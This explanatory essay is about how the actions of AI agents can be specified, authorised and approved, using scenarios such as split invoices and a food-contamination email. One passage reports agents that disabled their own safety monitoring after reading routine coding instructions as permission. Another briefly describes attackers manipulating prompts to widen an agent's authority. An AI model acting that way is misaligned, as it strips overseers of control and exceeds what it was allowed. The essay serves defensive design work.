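Learned world models have improved, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that a system's safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in its observations, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse and whose errors researchers can measure. It cites early results for parts of this idea, but the complete system is still a goal.

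Proofs about software have advanced faster. In Lahiri's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 70 per cent of the correct programs, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, older model, proved 11 per cent. Lahiri suggests that this ability may not have existed a year earlier.

That kind of progress has already changed the best-known attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme that Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Part of the programme was meant to develop a general-purpose way of using advanced AI under formal guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team for this work because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. It put more effort into the programme's software tools for modelling and verification instead.

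In 2026, ARIA announced a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible places to start because engineers designed the software and chips that would have to be modelled, whereas nobody has a comparable blueprint for a human body or an economy.

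## Deciding which intents are permitted

Suppose the office manager's company requires the finance director to approve any purchase above $5,000. She wants a $9,000 copier, so she asks the supplier for two $4,500 invoices and tells her agent to pay both. The formula matches her request, a verifier proves that the plan pays each invoice once, and her signature is genuine. Because each payment is below the company's limit, the agent does what she wants without the finance director being asked to approve the purchase.

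The specification records what the user means, but checking the plan against her request can't establish whether the agent should do what she asks.

Zhu and Wang, who designed the intent certificates, use terms that separate the two questions. *Expressed intent* is what the user typed, *inferred intent* is the software's reading of it, and *authorised intent* is the part of that reading that the organisation's policy allows. Translation errors make the inferred intent differ from the expressed intent. Authorised intent also depends on the policy, which Zhu and Wang's threat model assumes is correct. But Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use "authorized" to mean allowed under a stated policy, and they point out that a harmful policy can authorise harmful actions.

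### Whose rules apply

Surapani and colleagues arrange authority in five layers: the person, the operator (the organisation that sets up the agent), the main agent, its subagents and the tools. A user may ask for something the operator prohibits, or may have no right to use a tool the operator offers. People within the top layer can also want opposite things, because it includes both users and "data subjects", the people whom the data describes. Law enters as duties on organisations rather than as a separate layer. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt high-risk systems.

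Suppose the caterer phones on Monday to say that Friday's chicken may have been contaminated. The manager tells her agent, "Email the whole office a list of who ordered the chicken and who has called in sick."

| Authority | Position on the email |
|---|---|
| Manager | She wants to warn her colleagues quickly |
| Employer | It collected the lunch orders to buy food, and only the HR department may open sick-leave records |
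| Law | Data-protection law restricts the use of health information |
| Colleagues on the list | They want the warning, but may not want the office to know that they are ill |

Prohibitions are easy to combine, because an action can go ahead only if nobody with authority forbids it:

permitted(*a*) = user requests *a* ∧ employer allows *a* ∧ law allows *a*

This rule fails when one authority requires what another forbids. A safety rule might require the agent to report every illness to the caterer while a privacy rule forbids it from opening the sick-leave records, so the agent has to break one of them. Armesto and Kolb call this a *contract conflict*. A solver can detect the contradiction, but somebody has to decide which rule takes priority.

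A ranking of authorities is therefore not enough. A rule for conflicts also has to settle:

- which authority decides on which subject, since an employer may overrule the manager about spending but not about her own medical care
- who can grant an exception, and when it expires
- what the agent does while a contradiction remains unresolved
- whether the agent may act when no rule applies

The colleagues are the hardest to include. Surapani et al. describe training that teaches models to rank instructions, with the operator's first, the user's second and outside content last. This helps stop the agent from following orders in a stranger's email. But the colleagues haven't given any instructions, so the ranking doesn't protect them. Their interests count only if the user, the employer or the law has already taken them into account.

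### Allowed and forbidden purposes

The employer could write a list of purposes the agent may serve, or a list of purposes it may not. Both would handle the manager's email badly:

| Type of list | Purposes on the list | What happens to the email |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Ordering food, paying suppliers, booking rooms | The agent sends nothing, so nobody gets the warning |
| Forbidden | Marketing, performance reviews, selling data | The agent sends everything, including the names of people who are ill |

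The manager will notice a blocked warning at once and can ask someone to extend the list, but people may notice a missing prohibition only after the email has gone out. This is a good reason to use a list of allowed purposes for actions that are hard to undo, even though it will block some useful work.

Extending the list wouldn't fix this email, though. If the employer adds "safety warnings" to the allowed purposes, the agent can send the names too. Sending a safety warning is a good purpose, but it doesn't require the names.

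Research on databases offers finer control by attaching purposes to each item of data. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun and Li) allows an item to have several permitted purposes and lets privacy officers prohibit others explicitly. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) adds purposes that are allowed only under certain conditions. The employer could allow lunch orders to be used for safety warnings if each message goes only to the person who placed the order, and prohibit using sick-leave records in staff announcements. These rules would handle the email well, but only if someone had thought of them before the caterer phoned.

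### Why a stated purpose is hard to verify

*Purpose-based access control* is based on the idea that privacy depends on what people use data for. Bertino, Li and Byun, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection*, contrast this with ordinary access control, which is based on which user is doing what to which data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts data use by purpose. Under its principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation must specify its purposes when it collects personal data, and generally may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them.

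To avoid listing every purpose separately, many systems arrange them in a hierarchy, so that permission for "billing" also covers "payment reminders". *Purpose-based access policy on provenance and data algebra* (2019) uses a graph in which a purpose can have more than one parent. For example, "fraud checks" could belong under both "billing" and "security". If a policy allows billing but prohibits security work, it needs a rule for the overlap. One cautious rule is:

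access for purpose *q* = (*q* is under an allowed purpose) ∧ ¬(*q* is under a prohibited purpose)

Here the prohibition wins, so the agent can't use the data for fraud checks.

Software can also store decisions about which purposes are compatible. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes a framework that reads these relationships from a configuration file. Whoever edits the file decides whether a food-safety warning is compatible with "ordering lunch". The software applies that person's judgement consistently, but can't determine whether a court would agree.

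Another problem is that a purpose is often just a label. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) calls this one of the most serious problems in the field. The paper uses temporal logic to define a purpose by the workflow it belongs to. For example, reading an invoice might count as "paying a bill" only if the agent also checks the supplier and then makes the payment.

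Other systems work out the purpose from information about the user. In *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (2005), Byun, Bertino and Li use the person's role and attributes, and Kabir and colleagues also use the context of the request. This can stop a receptionist from claiming to run the payroll, but it can't show whether a payroll clerk who looks up a salary is doing her job or is curious.

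*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) explains this limit with the example of a doctor. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets the doctor open a patient's record only for certain purposes, such as treatment, research and billing. An auditor can see what the doctor did, but not why. The paper defines an action as being *for* a purpose if the person chose it while planning how to achieve that purpose. The auditor can then ask which purposes would explain the doctor's behaviour.

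Let *B*(*p*) be all the behaviour that fits purpose *p*. If treatment, research and billing are the only allowed purposes, the auditor can be sure that behaviour *b* is a violation when:

*b* ∉ *B*(treatment) ∪ *B*(research) ∪ *B*(billing)

This might catch a doctor who opens a stranger's record and does nothing with it. But if the doctor opens a patient's record out of curiosity the day before an appointment, the behaviour is also consistent with treatment, so the auditor can't prove a violation.

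An auditor can learn more from an agent's plan than from a doctor's behaviour, because the plan shows the intended next steps. But the purpose still comes from the user or from a model's reading of the request. A user who wants a colleague's home address for a bad reason can say it is for payroll. Defining the purpose as a workflow makes this lie harder to maintain, because the agent would also have to carry out the other payroll steps. The user could still keep the address afterwards.

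### Contracts that nobody can finish

Better labels and longer lists will still leave gaps. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare this problem to incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. A *complete contingent contract* would specify the reward for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts almost never do. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

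People cope with incomplete contracts because contracts also have *implied terms*. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, it has no reason to avoid the vase. A human worker with the same incomplete contract would walk around it, because she knows breaking it would be wrong and she might lose her job, have to pay for it or feel ashamed. If a case is unclear, she can ask, and a court can settle a dispute.

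Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need a similar source of outside norms. They want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would judge to be wrong in each situation, because they think writing those norms into the system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, breaking the vase may be the right choice if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, but it may not be if the vase is sacred to those patients.

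Their paper is about reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour, but its argument also applies to specifications. When a specification doesn't cover an action, the checker either allows it or blocks it by default. A language model has learned a lot about human norms, so it can make a more informed guess, but that guess may be wrong. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

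#### Does the argument hold in narrow domains?

An agent that can only read invoices and pay approved suppliers will never meet a vase. Some of the reasons for incomplete contracts are much weaker in such a setting:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Does it apply to the invoice agent? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Less, because the agent can do only two things |
| Writing detailed terms is expensive | Less, because the company can reuse the rules for thousands of invoices |
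| Nobody can verify some of the facts | Yes, because a payment system can't tell whether the caterer's food was safe |
| The parties plan to settle some questions later | Yes, but this can help, because the agent can pass unclear cases to a person |

Policies for narrow domains still have gaps, such as the ambiguities Cao found in the airline policy. But those ambiguities didn't affect most of the test tasks, so a company could reasonably automate the clear cases and have staff handle the rest.

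This works only if the agent can recognise an unclear case. Suppose the police arrest the printer's owner for fraud this morning. A clerk who heard the news would hold the payment and ask someone, but the supplier table still lists the printer as approved, so the agent treats the invoice as ordinary and pays it.

No contract covers everything, so somebody needs the authority to decide the remaining cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a standard result in contract theory that this authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the larger effect on the joint outcome. An agent's specification could at least name a person to decide cases its rules don't cover.

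### The intent gap

Surapani and colleagues use the term *intent gap* for the difference between proving that a key's holder signed something and proving that a person intended its effect. The gap is especially serious when a user approves a general goal and several agents turn it into actions.

The idea doesn't help with the copier, because the manager intended both payments. Closing the gap completely would only make it more certain that the agent was helping her avoid the finance director.

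Their discussion of how to write the rules is more useful for deciding what to permit. If a language model turns a request into the limits on its own actions, the model is writing the policy that governs it. An attacker who manipulates the prompt could then get wider authority from the very process that is supposed to restrict it. Surapani and colleagues suggest three ways to address this, none of which yet comes with formal guarantees:

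- The system proposes limits in readable language, and the user approves, narrows or rejects them.
- The organisation approves templates for common tasks in advance.
- Researchers develop provably sound ways to translate ordinary language into rules.

Of these, only templates involve a decision-maker other than the user and the model. The finance director, for example, could approve a template for paying invoices that treats all bills for one purchase as a single payment. Templates are less flexible, though, since few companies would have one for warning staff about contaminated chicken.

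### Intent compilation and delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb propose a more general structure called *intent compilation*, which turns a request into four written "contracts" that people can inspect. Their example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting."

| Contract | Question it answers | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What is the user asking for? | A flight for this traveller that arrives before the meeting |
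| Evidentiary | What information may the agent rely on? | The current travel policy, and airline data less than 15 minutes old |
| Procedural | How may the agent do it? | Check the policy, search for flights, then hold a fare |
| Institutional | On whose authority? | The agent may act alone on domestic trips in the same cabin that cost up to $200 more |

The *delegation envelope* *D* is the set of actions that satisfy all four:

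*D* = { *a* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }

The four symbols stand for the semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional tests. The agent may take any action inside the envelope without asking. It must refer any other action to a person or not take it. Companies already delegate to employees this way, by approving a rule once instead of every action.

Often the software can't be certain that an action passes all four tests. A second version of the envelope therefore requires more confidence for more serious actions:

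Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

*R*(*a*) measures how serious the action is, and α sets the required confidence. If each of the four tests independently has a 97 per cent chance of being satisfied, the chance that all four are satisfied is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5 per cent. That would be enough to hold a fare if holds require 80 per cent, but not to buy a ticket if purchases require 95 per cent. The protection depends on accurate probability estimates, which may come from the same kind of model that misread the request.

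Armesto and Kolb also add a test *G* for the whole sequence of actions. For example, a company might let the same person draft and approve payments, but not do both for one payment. The copier purchase needs such a test. If *G* adds up invoices for the same purchase, the total is $9,000 and the agent has to ask the finance director.

The framework's main contribution is separating what the user wants from what the institution allows, so a reviewer can tell which one failed. It also covers evidence and procedure, which a list of purposes doesn't. But much of it combines existing tools, such as access rules and workflow software, and the paper reports no experiments. It proposes a benchmark to test whether clearer contracts prevent more unauthorised actions than extra reasoning time for the model does. Armesto and Kolb are executives at a company that develops related systems, so independent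 tests would be especially valuable.

The paper's example shows how easily rules can leave gaps. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must escalate if the trip is international, the fare rises by more than $200 or there is a visa risk. Neither rule covers a domestic flight in a different cabin for an extra $100. Another line says "same cabin unless approved", so a sensible employee would probably ask. The paper also describes the agent asking about increases close to the $200 limit, although the rules let it go ahead. The example is only an illustration, but a real travel policy would be longer and have more such cases.

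### Limiting the damage when the rules are wrong

Keeping an agent to a narrow task reduces surprises, but it doesn't make the task acceptable. A debt-collection agent that can only look up phone numbers and send messages could still harass people. Narrow agents are also less useful in unusual situations, such as a food-safety scare, when a quick and flexible assistant might help most.

Another approach is to let the agent work alone only when someone can undo the result. Armesto and Kolb's examples are drafting a message without sending it and isolating an infected computer without deleting its data. These limits preserve much of the agent's usefulness, because a person can review a finished draft in seconds. But Zhu and Wang count an unjustified draft as a failure even if nobody has acted on it, because it stays in the system and someone may approve it later.

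Whether an action is reversible also depends on who is affected. A company can cancel a fare hold, but another traveller may have missed the seat while it was held. It can recall an email that says who was ill, but colleagues who have read it will still know. Any action that reveals personal information should therefore count as irreversible, even if the software has an "undo" button.

For actions that can't be undone, the usual safeguard is human approval. Surapani and colleagues suggest three levels:

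| Risk | Examples | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Routine reading | A narrow token and a log |
| Medium | Operations with moderate consequences | A check by the server or gateway |
| High | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders, changes to permissions | New approval from the person responsible |

Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt reading only "Allow this action?" is inadequate, because it doesn't show what authority the person is granting. A useful prompt would show the action, its inputs, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. It would also let the person edit the action or narrow the permission. People approve prompts mechanically when they see too many, but if prompts are too rare, they may come after an irreversible step. Surapani and colleagues regard how often to prompt as an open research question.

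Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a distinction from economics that explains why the content of the prompt matters. *Formal authority* is the right to make a decision, while *real authority* is the ability to put one's choice into effect. Someone who must approve a payment without seeing the invoice has formal authority, but in practice the agent has made the decision.

An approval, however well informed, has to come from the right person. The manager would approve both copier invoices, so the agent has to send the request to the finance director, whose rule is at stake. The HR department would have to decide whether the agent may use the sick-leave records for the email about the chicken. The colleagues who are ill have the strongest claim to be asked, but they are at home, and contacting them all could delay an urgent warning. The agent could instead immediately warn everyone who ordered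 the chicken, without naming anyone, and leave the list of sick colleagues for HR to consider.
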